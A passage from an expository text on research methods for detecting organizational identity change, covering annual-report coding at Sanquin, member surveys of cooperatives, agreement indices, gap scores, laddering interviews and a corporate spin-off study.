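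The demands of stakeholders, the people and bodies on whom an organization depends, better explain the normative emphasis. Staff believed that a noncommercial image would help Sanquin recruit donors and keep the government's goodwill. From 2012, the health minister pressed for a legal restructuring to protect the blood supply in case the pharmaceutical activities failed. This gave Sanquin another reason to reassure the ministry and parliament that it still put the public interest first. This account explains why the reports moved away from the turnover figures instead of following them. It also relies on inside knowledge of what people at Sanquin were trying to achieve, which coders could not have found in the texts.

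All these explanations came after the results, and the team doesn't test them against one another. A stronger test would use the context to predict the next few reports before anyone had coded them. For example, a researcher could have written down in 2015 that the normative share would rise under the diplomat and by roughly how much.

### Volatile identity or volatile communication

Heckert and his colleagues conclude that their study shows "the volatility of identity" and that organizations with two identities can adapt quickly by emphasizing one or the other. They think an identity changes within a certain range while the organization remains continuous, much as a person keeps some traits and replaces others.

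The series supports the narrower conclusion that Sanquin's projected identity was volatile. The researchers themselves observe that the emphasis in the reports seemed to depend less on the year's events than on a wish to highlight neglected or agreeable features. If members' beliefs had followed the reports, they would have swung towards the utilitarian identity in 2014 and back again soon afterwards, but staff described a steady movement in one direction. The proportions of the turnover also reversed over 18 years, and investments in making medicines for foreign markets are hard to undo quickly. Whetten regards commitments of this kind as the mark of a genuine identity claim.

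The best evidence for the opposite view is that press coverage changed in the same direction in 2014. Journalists described Sanquin as business-like in 51% of that year's articles, compared with 26% over the whole period, and as commercial in 32%, compared with 8%. The share mentioning its concern for people fell to 30%, from an average of 51%. Sanquin would normally have published its report on 2014 in the following year, so journalists are unlikely to have taken the new emphasis from it. Something outside the report had probably changed, but that may have been Sanquin's finances. Journalists and Sanquin may both have had to write about a year of financial trouble, without any change in what members thought Sanquin was.

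Researchers who equate identity with public claims would still call this a volatile identity, but that disagreement is largely about what "identity" means. To find out whether the reports reflect anything lasting, a researcher could code other texts from the same year, such as Sanquin's website, which Heckert and his colleagues also propose. If the website and the 2014 report had similar utilitarian shares, it would be less likely that an editor's taste caused the peak.

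### Old labels with new meanings

Content can also seem stable when its meaning has changed. Chreim (2005), in *The Continuity–Change Duality in Narrative Texts of Organizational Identity*, studied how the senior managers of a Canadian bank presented it as both changing and staying the same. She read their texts as an evolving narrative. The managers kept using broad labels while adding some meanings and removing others. They also selected what to report from the past, contrasted the "modern and attractive" with the outdated, and borrowed themes from wider public debate.

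Suppose a bank describes itself as "close to our customers" in three of its annual reports.

| Report | Uses of the label | What the bank describes under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 5 | Branches in small towns, with managers who know borrowers by name |
| 1994 | 5 | The same branches, and advice by telephone |
| 2000 | 5 | Advice by telephone, and a website that is open at any hour |

The bank had added a new meaning to closeness to customers by 1994 and dropped the original one by 2000. This is gamma change, as with the school that moved online. A word count misses it because the count is 5 in all three reports. Coders who recorded only whether each report mentioned closeness to customers would also miss it, since they would answer yes each time. A researcher could detect the change by counting the words near the label, such as "branch" and "website", or by reading the passages.

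It is debatable whether such a bank has changed its identity. Its managers could sincerely say that it has always been close to its customers and has only found better ways to stay close to them. A farmer whose branch has closed might think this is nonsense. Chreim compared the managers' narrative with accounts in the business press, which sometimes confirmed the value of the changes and sometimes judged them differently. These outside accounts are useful because the managers had described the changes in words that made them seem continuous with the past.

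Basque and Langley (2018) found a similar pattern in an organization that kept referring to its founder in its communications through major transformations. The links between the founder and the organization's identity became more abstract over time. Counting mentions of the founder's name would not show this change in what he stood for.

Chreim acknowledges that the texts remain open to several readings and that narrative research can't give an indisputable account. A researcher who reads the 1988 and 2000 reports this way can't easily tell how much another reader's interpretation would differ. The Sanquin team could check agreement between coders, but their fixed indicators might have missed a change of meaning in a phrase like "the patient comes first". For a long series, it would probably be best to count first, then closely read the reports around each apparent change and a few from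 years when the counts were stable.

### A record for every year

Annual reports have a strong positive bias, since organizations use them to present themselves as they would like to appear. This bias would matter less for detecting change if it affected every year equally. But an organization may have more reason to reassure its readers in a bad year, so the bias can grow when its identity is under the most strain.

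The reports' writers and intended readers also change. After a change of leadership, the new president usually writes the introduction, and a new communications team may prefer interviews with donors to descriptions of departments. A report that once mainly addressed donors may later have to satisfy a parliament. Even with the same coding scheme, a change in the numbers may therefore reflect who wrote the report or for whom. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the reports with other sources. Milne (2019), for example, supplemented the annual reports of three British magazine publishers with press articles, industry blogs and interviews.

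A new law on financial risk may also add several pages of business language to every report in a sector, even though none of the organizations has become more commercial. The Sanquin team avoided some of this problem by coding only the general text. Changes in legal structure are harder to deal with. According to its *Annual reports* page, Sanquin has more recently published separate reports for the blood supply foundation and for Sanquin Health Solutions Group, a company under it. If a researcher continued the old series using only the foundation's reports, utilitarian content might fall sharply just because it had moved to another document.

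Still, annual reports provide a record written at the time for every year. Surveys of members seldom do, because few organizations have asked their staff the same questions about identity for 19 years. Employees who describe in 2016 how Sanquin has changed since 2013 rely on memories that may depend on how they feel about the organization now. The 1998 report dates from before commercial activities brought in most of the turnover, so knowledge of that change could not have influenced it.

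Other researchers can also recode the old reports, whereas they can't go back and ask the staff of 1998 a question that a survey left out. Heckert and his colleagues developed some of their indicators from interviews with staff who knew Sanquin's history, so the codebook may lack a theme that mattered in 1998 but that people later forgot. A researcher who suspects this can draw up new indicators from the earliest reports and apply them to the whole series.

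## Member surveys in cooperatives and universities

A yearly survey of Sanquin's staff would have recorded perceived identity directly, but Heckert and his colleagues did not have one. In such a survey, the researcher lists features and asks members how well each describes their organization. It is hard to choose the features and to draw a conclusion about the organization from many members' answers.

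### Rating an organization against two ideal types

Extended metaphor analysis compares an organization with two familiar kinds of organization. Albert and Whetten's original comparison of the university with a church and a business involved no questionnaire, but later researchers turned the method into a survey. They choose two ideal types whose values partly conflict, as loyalty to relatives and the pursuit of profit may in a family business. They then list the typical traits of each type and ask members how far their organization has each trait. Ravasi and Canato explain that researchers must first learn which two types matter in the organizations they study, usually through interviews with key informants or focus groups.

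An ordinary survey can mix any features, such as "innovative", "friendly" and "slow to decide". Extended metaphor analysis requires the traits to form two coherent sets, such as those of a family and those of a business, which makes the results easier to interpret. If scores for all the business traits rise together, members probably see the organization as more of a business, whereas a rise in "friendly" alone could mean many things. But the researcher chooses the sets and may choose the wrong ones. If the members of a credit union think of it mainly as a neighbourhood club, a questionnaire about families and businesses will still produce two neat scores, and the researcher won't be able to tell from them that the sets were wrong.

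### Rural cooperatives as they are and as they should be

A cooperative is a business owned by the people who use it, such as farmers who jointly buy fuel or sell grain. In *Members' Identification with Multiple-Identity Organizations* (2002), Foreman and Whetten surveyed members of rural cooperatives in the United States, which they regarded as typical of organizations with both a "family" and a "business" identity. Hogeland (2015), in *Managing Uncertainty and Expectations*, describes the two sides in that study as normative, which includes family and ideology, and utilitarian, which includes economic rationality, profit maximization and self-interest. Cooperatives had long used education to reinforce agrarian traditions, and many members put such goals first. Members may therefore disagree about whether their cooperative should close an unprofitable feed store.

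Foreman and Whetten compared what members perceived their organization's identity to be with what they thought it should be. The table shows how such a comparison could work for one member, using invented statements and ratings from 1 to 5.

| Statement about the cooperative | As it is | As it should be | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets members the best price (business) | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Professional managers run it (business) | 5 | 3 | +2 |
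| It helps members through a bad year (family) | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| It keeps up farming traditions (family) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the researcher ignores the signs, the average gap is 1.5 for both identities. With the signs, it is +0.5 for business and −1.5 for family. The second calculation shows that this member mostly wants more of the family side, but the two complaints about the business side partly cancel out. The researcher has to choose the calculation that suits the question, ideally before seeing the results.

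Foreman and Whetten found that congruence, a close match between the identity members perceived in their local cooperative and the one they expected, had a significant effect on their commitment to it. For cooperatives as a type of organization, congruence had significant effects on cognitive legitimacy, roughly whether people find it natural that such organizations exist, and on pragmatic legitimacy, whether people think such organizations serve their interests. Separating the two levels is useful because a farmer can be disappointed with the local cooperative and still believe in cooperatives.

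Their model treats identification as the comparison between how members see the organization and how they want it to be, although commitment is closer to the usual sense of the word. The result means that members who see a mismatch tend to be less attached. That is hardly surprising, but few researchers had tested such models before. The result doesn't show that having two identities is harmful, because a member who sees both a family and a business, and wants both, has no mismatch. Ravasi and Canato nonetheless summarize the study as finding that dual identities lead members to dis-identify.

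The reported "effect" may also be only a correlation. A farmer who is angry about a late payment may rate the cooperative's current identity low and also report low commitment. Enough such farmers would produce the correlation even if nobody had compared the cooperative with an ideal.

In *Organizational attachment in hybrids*, Foreman (2024) surveyed members of agricultural cooperatives and measured the gaps for social and economic identity separately. Each gap was significantly related to members' commitment and to whether they would leave, speak up or stay loyal. A single overall gap would have hidden these separate relationships, because a member who wants better prices and one who wants more solidarity could have the same score, though they would presumably welcome opposite reforms.

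### What a gap score hides

A gap score combines two answers into one number and thereby loses information. Call the perceived rating P, the expected rating E and commitment C. A researcher who predicts commitment from the signed gap uses the equation

C = a + b(P − E) = a + bP − bE.

This forces P and E to have equal and opposite weights, but what the cooperative does now might matter three times as much to members as what they think it should do. The gap is also zero both for a farmer who answers 1 and 1 for "it helps members through a bad year" and for one who answers 5 and 5, although the second farmer depends on the cooperative for something important and may be much more committed to it.

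Foreman and Whetten cite Edwards's critique of research on congruence and a paper by Edwards and Parry on alternatives to difference scores. The best-known alternative is polynomial regression, which keeps the two ratings separate:

C = a + b₁P + b₂E + b₃P² + b₄PE + b₅E².

The squared gap is a special case of this equation. Since (P − E)² = P² − 2PE + E², using it means assuming that b₁ and b₂ are zero, b₃ equals b₅, and b₄ is −2 times b₃. A researcher can check these assumptions against the data by fitting the longer equation.

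Gap scores are also less reliable than the ratings used to calculate them. If P and E have equal variances, reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the signed gap is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Half of the variation in the gap would then be measurement error, compared with a fifth of the variation in each rating.

The gap can change when only the members' expectations have changed, which is the worst problem with using it to detect a change of identity. Say a farmer rates the cooperative's help in bad years as 2 and thinks it should be 5. Five years later, the farmer still gives it a 2 but now thinks that is about right. The gap has closed, though the farmer's view of what the cooperative is hasn't changed. A researcher interested in change should report the perceived ratings separately and use the gap only to study members' attachment.

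### Executives at 372 colleges and universities

Gioia and Thomas (1996), in *Identity, image, and issue interpretation*, asked how top management teams make sense of issues that affect strategic change. They developed a model from a case study of one university, then tested it with a survey of 611 executives from 372 American colleges and universities.

Ravasi and Canato count the survey as an application of extended metaphor analysis. Such identity scales measure the relative weight of two sets of traits. For example, an executive might rate how far the university keeps courses for their financial return, which is a utilitarian trait, and how far it keeps them because scholars think they ought to exist, which is a normative one. Neither answer is better, so respondents should be somewhat less likely to flatter the university than if they were asked whether it is excellent.

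Gioia and Thomas found that, during change, executives' perceptions of identity and image were key to how they interpreted issues. The image they wanted their institution to have in the future was especially important. These executives mainly distinguished "strategic" issues from "political" ones, rather than threats from opportunities, as business researchers commonly assumed managers did. A plan to close a small classics department, for instance, could look like a strategic question about what the university should teach or a political one about whose budget would shrink.

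The study used identity to explain how executives interpret issues, and a single survey can't show whether any university's identity had changed. The importance of the desired image also suggests that respondents' hopes may affect how they rate the present. For example, a president who has spent two years promoting the college as a future research university may rate it partly as one already. Asking separately about the present and the desired future, as Foreman and Whetten did with cooperatives, at least lets respondents report their hopes separately.

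The average was only 1.6 executives per institution, and at least 133 of the 372 institutions had just one respondent. This is no great problem for a study of how executives think, but it matters for describing the universities, because one person's answer can't show whether colleagues agree.

### From individual ratings to an organization

To describe an organization from individual answers, researchers usually average the ratings, and they need some evidence that the average represents a shared view. A common check is the agreement index r_wg, which compares the spread of members' answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

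r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²_E.

Here s² is the variance of the answers within the organization, and σ²_E is the variance expected if everyone chose at random. On a five-point item with every answer equally likely, the mean is 3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Their average is 2, so σ²_E = 2.

The following table gives the index for four groups of ten members, all with the same mean. For the second group, s² is the sum of ten squared distances of 1 from the mean, divided by nine (one less than the number of members), which is about 1.11. The index is 1 − 1.11/2, or about 0.44.

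| Answers from ten members | Mean | s² | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five answer 2 and five answer 4 | 3 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| Two choose each answer from 1 to 5 | 3 | 2.22 | −0.11 |
| Five answer 1 and five answer 5 | 3 | 4.44 | −1.22 |

A researcher who published only the means would describe these four organizations as identical, even though nobody in the last one thinks 3 is the right answer. Researchers often replace negative agreement scores with zero, which is convenient but makes an organization with two opposing camps look the same as one whose members answered at random.

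The index depends heavily on what counts as random. Members tend to be polite about their organization, so people with no real opinion may choose 4 or 5 far more often than 1. If two of ten members answer 3, four answer 4 and four answer 5, the variance is 0.62 and r_wg is 0.69, close to the 0.7 that many researchers accept as sufficient. But if people without an opinion would choose 3, 4 and 5 in the same proportions, σ²_E is 0.56 and r_wg falls to −0.11, which means the answers show no agreement beyond politeness. Calculating the index with several plausible baselines would show how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

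No cutoff can settle how many members must recognize a feature for it to count as part of an organization's identity. Ravasi and Canato think that a feature is easy to classify if 90% or 10% of members recognize it. They suspect that few researchers have used surveys to explain what happens in whole organizations partly because there is no rule for the cases in between. It seems better to publish the distribution of answers, so that readers can apply their own standard for what counts as shared.

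Members can agree strongly about a feature that their organization shares with others. If the members of every cooperative in a county give 5 to "its members own it", r_wg, an index of agreement within a group, is 1 everywhere, but the item doesn't distinguish one cooperative from another. Researchers who want to compare organizations therefore also calculate an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that lies between organizations rather than within them.

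The index also does not show who disagrees with whom. In the second group in the table, the five who answer 2 might all be musicians and the five who answer 4 all administrators. Glynn's *When Cymbals Become Symbols* (2000) describes such a division at the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, where the 1996 strike brought out latent identity conflicts. If the opinions were scattered across both professions, r_wg would still be 0.44, but a strike along professional lines would presumably be less likely. A survey should therefore record each respondent's group and report results by group.

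A survey average can change because the mix of members changes, even if nobody's views do. Cicognani, Palestini and colleagues (2012), in *Social Identification and Sense of Community Among Members of a Cooperative Company*, surveyed all 805 members of a large cooperative, of whom 67.7% were partners and the rest employees. They measured perceived cooperative values separately from identification. Suppose the partners in such a company rated its cooperative values at 4.2 on average and the employees at 3.0. The overall mean would be about 3.8. If the company then hired until employees made up half of its members, the mean would fall to 3.6, even though neither group's views had changed. Whether this is a change of identity depends on whether identity means the views of typical members or of the membership as a whole.

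Oliver and Roos (2003), in *Constructing Organizational Identity*, reject averaging because data from separate individuals leave out how members influence one another. They had the management teams of divisions in three multinational companies build their organization's identity from Lego. Each manager first built a version alone, and the team then made a shared one. According to Oliver and Roos, the exercise brought up thoughts that the managers had never discussed. The shared model comes from the group, although a confident manager may have built most of it. It would also be hard to say how much two models would have to differ to show a change in identity.

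### When leaders disagree about who they are

Researchers can measure disagreement itself, though it is usually an obstacle to averaging. In *Organizational Identity and Firm Performance* (2006), Voss, Cable and Voss studied 113 nonprofit professional theatres, each with two top leaders responsible for different parts of the organization. They compared the two leaders' views on five values that distinguish theatres. *Linking organizational values to relationships with external constituents* (Voss and colleagues, 2000) had explored which values characterize such theatres.

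Theatres whose leaders disagreed about identity had lower ticket revenues and net income, and performance was lowest where disagreement was extreme. Some results suggested that minor disagreement may do no harm. Voss, Cable and Voss conclude that the findings generally support the view that leaders should promote a single identity.

That advice goes further than the evidence. A theatre that is losing money gives its leaders more to argue about, so poor results may cause the disagreement. The leaders may also disagree because their theatre faces an unusually difficult choice between staging challenging plays and filling seats, which would hurt its finances even if they agreed. The study establishes more firmly that disagreement about identity is related to something outside the questionnaire. If the differences between the two leaders' ratings had been only noise, they would probably not have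 been related to ticket sales.

When two respondents' answers to a five-point item differ by d points, s² is d²/2, so r_wg is 1 − d²/4. Leaders one point apart score 0.75, which passes the usual cutoff, and leaders two points apart score 0. One careless answer can therefore move a theatre from acceptable agreement to none. Using several items helps, since the same leader is unlikely to make careless mistakes in the same direction on all of them.

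Agreement among members can also change while the mean stays the same. For example, an artistic director and a managing director may rate the importance of commercial success in their theatre as 2 and 4. After three difficult seasons, both answer 3. The mean has not changed, but the two directors, who used to have different ideas of what the theatre was, now share one. In a merger, a united staff may split into two camps while the mean stays at 3. Researchers who use a survey to detect change should report the mean and the spread at both dates.

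### What a survey leaves out

Members can rate only the features that a survey lists. During a long drought, farmers may come to regard their cooperative above all as a lender, and a questionnaire about prices and traditions would miss this change. Questionnaires for AI models have the same limitation. Researchers usually address it by conducting interviews before they write the questionnaire. Ravasi and Canato report that researchers either study one organization and write some items for it, or study a population of organizations with typical features in common, as Foreman and Whetten did. The first approach gives more relevant items, while the second allows comparisons between organizations.

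Interviews before the survey answer this objection only in part, because the feature that matters most to members after a change may not have existed when they were interviewed. A researcher can repeat the interviews before each later survey and add new items while keeping all the old ones for comparison. Open-ended questions also help, because members can mention features the researcher has not listed. Caroline Bartel's study of a large American food company combined 50 interviews with a survey that included some of these questions.

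A harder problem is that members are often unaware of what they believe about their organization. Farmers may never have put into words that their cooperative doesn't turn away a neighbour in trouble, and would notice only when a new manager turned one away. Interviewers who ask what the cooperative stands for may not hear about this belief, and so leave it out of the questionnaire. The laddering method, in which interviewers start from members' daily work, is meant to uncover such beliefs, but none of the studies that Ravasi and Canato reviewed used it.

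Members can also give the same score but mean different things by it. Two members may both give 5 to "our cooperative is like a family", one because it helps people through bad harvests and the other because the chairman's relatives hold all the good jobs. The agreement index for these two is 1, the maximum. If the typical meaning shifts from the first to the second over ten years, the mean can stay at 5, so researchers test for measurement invariance before comparing surveys from different dates. Asking a few respondents to explain their ratings is an easy way to discover the problem, although it won't show how common each meaning is.

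Finally, a survey taken once can't show change. Repeated surveys are rarer, and dropout can bias them. Researchers surveyed 1,504 physicians about their health care systems but collected follow-up data from only 285 of them a year later. The physicians who answered twice may well be more attached to their organization than those who didn't, so their answers may not represent everyone else's.

Drawing a new sample each time avoids this problem. Hansen, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *The commitment of farmers to traditional and hybrid cooperatives*, used representative samples of Finnish farmers from 2010, 2013 and 2016. The dairy farmers belonged to traditional cooperatives, while the animal breeders delivered to hybrid ones with some external investors. Comparing the two is useful because a change that appears in only one kind of cooperative is unlikely to come from a general change in farmers'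 mood. Hansen and colleagues point out that perceptions may shift as cooperatives gradually adapt to their markets. However, they studied commitment, and farmers can become less committed to a cooperative even if they would still describe it the same way.

Surveying a new sample each time also makes it impossible to follow individuals. If the average rating rises, members may have changed their minds, or the most critical ones may have left. A good compromise would be to survey some of the same people each time alongside a new sample, and to repeat the first survey with a small group after a few weeks. That repeat would estimate retest variation, which surveys three years apart can't do because the cooperative may have changed between them.

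## Interviews that start from daily work: the laddering method

Laddering is an interviewing method for uncovering beliefs that members have never put into words. The interviewer asks a member what they did at work, then why it mattered, then why that answer mattered, and continues until the member has nothing to add. Van Riel and Balmer (1997) explain in *Corporate identity* that the technique was first used to study the image of products and brands, and that Johan van Rekom adapted it to organizations. In *Means-End Relations*, van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) give an example from airline research, in which a passenger's answers led from the type of aircraft to more space, physical comfort, getting more done, accomplishment and finally self-esteem.

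Van Rekom, van Riel and Wierenga (2000), in *Sensemaking from Actions*, argue that members' actions reveal more about an organization than their claims do. An airline booking clerk's praise for customer-friendliness, for example, carries more weight if the clerk has just spent an hour finding an agitated customer a seat on a full flight. The researchers hope to learn the reasons behind what people do, which may differ from the reasons people give when asked about their principles.

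The interview begins with "What is your job?", which is easy to answer. People tend to describe what others expect of them, so the interviewer asks for specifics, such as what the person did at ten o'clock yesterday morning. Once the person mentions something they chose to do, the interviewer asks, "Why do you do it this way?" and then repeatedly, "Why is this important to you?" When the person has no more answers, the interviewer picks another action and starts again.

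One manager in the study took some clients to a tennis tournament and others to a golf clinic, both times to meet them outside the business environment, which in turn served further ends. A colleague organized the golf clinic, and the two men's chains of reasons both included "building a network of relationships". The researchers call any means or end a concept, and a concept is central if many chains pass through it. Because different people's chains connect in this way, a researcher can describe the organization by interviewing people who each know only part of it.

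### The study of an information technology company

Van Rekom and colleagues interviewed 25 of the company's 900 employees, chosen at random from all four main job categories. The interviews produced 54 concepts that at least six people mentioned. To test reliability, the researchers split the interviews randomly into two groups and compared the results. Agreement between the groups was fairly good for the concepts (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poor for the links between them (0.55 at best). An interviewer follows one chain at a time and misses most of the side connections, so the researchers used a survey to map the links.

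Asking about every possible link between 54 concepts would have taken 2,862 questions, so the researchers had the company's top managers shorten the list. They projected a map of the concepts and gradually uncovered it from the top until the managers thought the visible concepts were enough to identify their company uniquely. This left 24 concepts and 552 possible links, which the researchers divided among three versions of the questionnaire. Respondents marked each link right or wrong. A typical question was whether keeping each other informed is important for satisfying the client. Of the 248 employees who received a questionnaire, 146 returned it.

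The result is a table with a row for each concept as a means and a column for each concept as an end. For example, 96% of respondents agreed that bringing in orders is a means to making a profit, while 43% agreed that making a profit is a means to bringing in orders. Because the questionnaire had three versions, only about 49 people answered each question. Even so, the percentages from odd- and even-numbered questionnaires correlated at 0.90.

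A concept's centrality is the sum of its row plus the sum of its column:

centrality = agreement that it serves each other concept + agreement that each other concept serves it.

With 24 concepts, the highest possible score is 46. "Be professional" scored 15.73 as a means and 15.18 as an end, for a total of 30.91, the highest in the company. Recruiting people internally for projects scored lowest, at 12.22.

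### A small network

Suppose ten nurses at a hospital have mentioned four actions and three values, and then answer a survey about the links between them. Each number below is the share of nurses who agree that the action or value in that row serves the one in that column. To keep the table small, assume no nurse thinks that any action or value serves an action.

| Means | Safety | Trust | Learning |
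|---|---|---|---|
| Check each dose with a colleague | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Write a full handover note | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sit with a worried patient | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Let a student take blood pressure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Safety | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trust | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| Learning | 0.9 | 0.5 | – |

If the researcher draws only the links that at least 90% of the nurses accept, the cut-off in the company study, the network looks like this:

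```
Check each dose with a colleague  ---> Safety
Write a full handover note        ---> Safety
Let a student take blood pressure ---> Learning ---> Safety ---> Trust
Sit with a worried patient        ---> Trust
```

The column for safety adds up to 3.7 and its row to 1.0, so its centrality is 4.7. Trust scores 3.1 + 0.9 = 4.0 and learning 2.0 + 1.4 = 3.4. The actions have only row sums, which range from 1.2 for letting a student practise to 1.6 for checking doses. Trust is at the top of the ladder, but safety is more central because more of the nurses' work leads to it.

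The scores depend on the list. If the researcher added five actions about saving money, efficiency might overtake safety even though no nurse had changed her mind. Anyone using centrality to detect change therefore has to ask about the same concepts at both dates.

The formula also gives a value equal credit for being a means and for being an end, so a value that members pursued only for its own sake could score at most 23 out of 46, which is odd for a measure of values. At the company, making a profit scored 14.85 as an end but only 7.72 as a means.

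### Importance and stability

Nine months after the first survey, van Rekom and colleagues sent a second questionnaire to 410 employees, of whom 143 replied. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important each concept was in their work, how self-evident it was and how intensively they worked on it. If the method was valid, employees should have been more committed to the more central concepts. Across the 23 concepts with ratings, centrality correlated at 0.91 with importance, 0.86 with self-evidence and 0.80 with working intensity.

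These are high correlations, especially since the ratings came from a separate survey. But a single factor accounted for 96% of the variation in the three ratings, so this is closer to one test than three. The researchers also describe the ratings as independently observed indicators of what guides behaviour, but employees reported how hard they worked on things, and nobody observed their behaviour. A simpler explanation of the correlations is that some concepts sound good. People may readily agree that "deliver quality" serves almost any purpose, and nine months later their colleagues may rate it as important for the same reason.

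In *A Methodology for Assessing Organizational Core Values*, van Rekom, van Riel and Wierenga (2006) report that the most central values were also the most stable over time. In 2000, they had left open how enduring such values were. The finding supports van Rekom's (1997) suggestion, in *Deriving an operational measure of corporate identity*, that centrality in the means-end structure might cover all three parts of Albert and Whetten's definition, including continuity.

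A plausible reason for this stability is that, as Van Rekom and Wierenga point out, a change in one connection has little effect on a concept that has many others. Losing a link that everyone had accepted would lower the score of "be professional" by about 3%, but that of internal recruitment by 8%. The scoring method therefore makes central values somewhat stable. Importance ratings have a similar problem, because "deliver quality" already averaged 6.66 out of 7 and could hardly rise. So the finding is weaker evidence than it seems that central values are hard to change.

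If central values change least, a fall in one of them would be a strong sign that the organization had changed. Less central values might show a change earlier, but they might also vary more between surveys even when the organization hasn't changed.

An example from the company shows how difficult this is to judge. In the interviews, bringing in orders seemed to be the dominant goal. Management thought this was far too prominent and immediately changed the reward structure to emphasize profitability and client satisfaction more. In the first survey, bringing in orders ranked only tenth for centrality, and in the second it had the fourth-lowest rating for working intensity. The new rewards may have changed what employees worked for, but the interviews and the two surveys each used different questions, which may be the only reason for the apparent decline.

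### Compared with asking what is important

In a conventional value survey, members rate the importance of each value on a list. Van Rekom and colleagues claim that their method finds the values members show in daily behaviour rather than truisms they merely profess. The importance ratings in the second questionnaire are essentially a conventional survey of the same company, so the two methods can be compared directly.

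| Concept | Centrality | Rank | Importance (1–7) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 30.91 | 1 | 6.35 | 4 |
| Deliver quality | 29.74 | 3 | 6.66 | 1 |
| Motivate employees | 28.61 | 5 | 5.84 | 12 |
| Satisfy the client | 27.28 | 7 | 6.54 | 2 |
| Bring in orders | 25.54 | 10 | 5.41 | 17 |

The table shows some of the larger differences, and the two rankings are otherwise similar. A close match between centrality and rated importance helps the method in the researchers' validity test, but it also weakens the case for asking 552 questions when 24 would do. They can't use a correlation of 0.91 with ordinary ratings as proof of validity and also claim that those ratings mostly collect truisms.

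Staff saw motivating employees as a means to almost everything else, which may explain why it was more central than important. Perhaps few of them regarded it as part of their own job. The list of concepts to be rated also came from the interviews. A researcher who had taken a standard list of values from a textbook might never have asked about assessing the client's problem or keeping colleagues informed.

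The network's greatest advantage for detecting change may be that it records what members connect with a value. Suppose nurses rate the importance of trust at 6.5 both before and after a merger, but they first think sitting with worried patients serves trust and later think publishing waiting times does. The ratings would miss this gamma change, but the links would show it, as long as both actions were on the list at both dates.

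### Reasons given afterwards

People answer "why" questions after they have acted, and they may invent a respectable reason. The manager who took a client to a golf clinic may have done so because of a liking for golf. Van Rekom and colleagues accept that the answers are justifications. Following the organizational psychologist Karl Weick, they argue that people build the richest justifications for the actions they are most committed to, and that these justifications then lead them to repeat the actions, so an invented reason can become a real one. This defence is reasonable for habits that people often have to explain, but much less so for something a consultant did once and had never thought about before the interview.

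Laddering also relies on what people say about their work rather than on observing what they do, even though it starts from an action. The interviewer hears about the golf clinic, for example, but doesn't attend it. By the survey stage, respondents are judging general statements about their work, much as they would in any questionnaire.

The repeated question may create part of the structure. Van Rekom and Wierenga argue that it leads people to give more and more abstract answers and gives them no chance to say that two things serve each other. They tested this with two surveys that asked about every link in both directions. One covered 136 Dutch students' reasons for choosing an employer, and the other appears to use the data from the information technology company. In both, people who said that A served B were more likely than chance to say that B served A. At the company, at least 94%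 agreed that professionalism serves quality and that quality serves professionalism.

A value's place at the top of a ladder is therefore a poor indicator of its importance. Among the students, a concept's importance had almost no correlation with its level on the ladder (−0.09) but a correlation of 0.74 with its centrality. In a later version, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, van Rekom and Wierenga (2007) advise researchers to test for a hierarchy before assuming one.

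### Central to the work, but not distinctive

The three most central concepts at the company were being professional, achieving a good result and delivering quality, but these would probably also be the most central at its competitors or at an accounting firm. Van Rekom and colleagues recognize that the concepts at the top of their map may be too general and those at the bottom too specific to individual jobs. They suggest looking for a company's most characteristic concepts in the middle, but their survey covered the 24 concepts nearest the top. In the invented hospital, safety is the most central value, as it would be in most hospitals, while learning, which makes it a teaching hospital, is the least central. To measure distinctiveness, a researcher would have to survey several organizations with the same list and compare their scores.

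What drives people's work can also differ from what they think their organization is. A nurse may explain everything she does by patient safety but, when asked what kind of hospital she works in, say it is Catholic. Van Rekom and van Riel proposed studying this relationship. Without such a study, it is safer to treat the central concepts as shared reasons for acting, some of which may also be identity beliefs.

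Ravasi and Canato found no studies that used laddering in their review. They suggest that researchers either didn't know the technique or distrusted a tool from another field of business studies. Cost is probably another reason, since the method requires trained interviewers. The review may also have missed laddering studies because of its search terms. The 2006 article appeared in one of the journals the review covered, but its title and abstract refer to "core values" instead of "organizational identity". *Eliciting information about organizational culture via laddering* (Rugg, Eva and colleagues, 2002) also uses a different term for its subject. A researcher looking for an earlier laddering study to repeat should search for values and culture as well as identity.

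## Interviews before and after a corporate spin-off

In a laddering interview, members talk about their work, and the researcher has to connect their answers with the organization's identity. An interviewer can also ask members directly what kind of organization they belong to, and ask again after a major event. Corley and Gioia (2004), in *Identity ambiguity and change in the wake of a corporate spin-off*, studied one such event, in which a company turned one of its units into an independent company. The unit was the best performer of a Fortune 100 company, one of the hundred largest in the United States by revenue.

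A spin-off is useful for studying identity change because members of a unit can partly answer "who are we?" by naming the parent company, and that answer becomes false on a known date. Sanquin's turnover, by contrast, took 18 years to reverse, so nobody could say in which year to look for a change of identity. But a newly independent company may also get a new name, new shareholders and new managers within a few months, and a researcher can't easily tell which of these changed members' views.

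Corley and Gioia began interviewing before the unit became independent and continued afterwards. They also collected documents and observed people at work. They worked inductively, as researchers do when building grounded theory. An interviewer working this way prepares some topics but follows up whatever the informant brings up. Similar studies in Ravasi and Canato's review used between 13 and 232 interviews. Those with few interviews usually had more archival material or drew conclusions about only one group, such as top managers.

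### A period of ambiguity

The study's main finding is that members went through a period of identity ambiguity, a shared uncertainty about what their organization was. They had labels for the new company but no settled idea of what the labels meant.

Corley and Gioia trace the ambiguity to three sources. First, members could no longer compare their organization with the parent's other divisions and had to compare it with competitors instead. Second, members saw that the company differed from what they remembered or had hoped it would be. Third, their own view of the company differed from how they thought outsiders saw it. Members also faced too many changes at once to make sense of, which the researchers call change overload. The leaders felt pressure to explain what the company was, and responded by refining their picture of its future, promoting its brand and trying to behave in the way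 they wanted others to.

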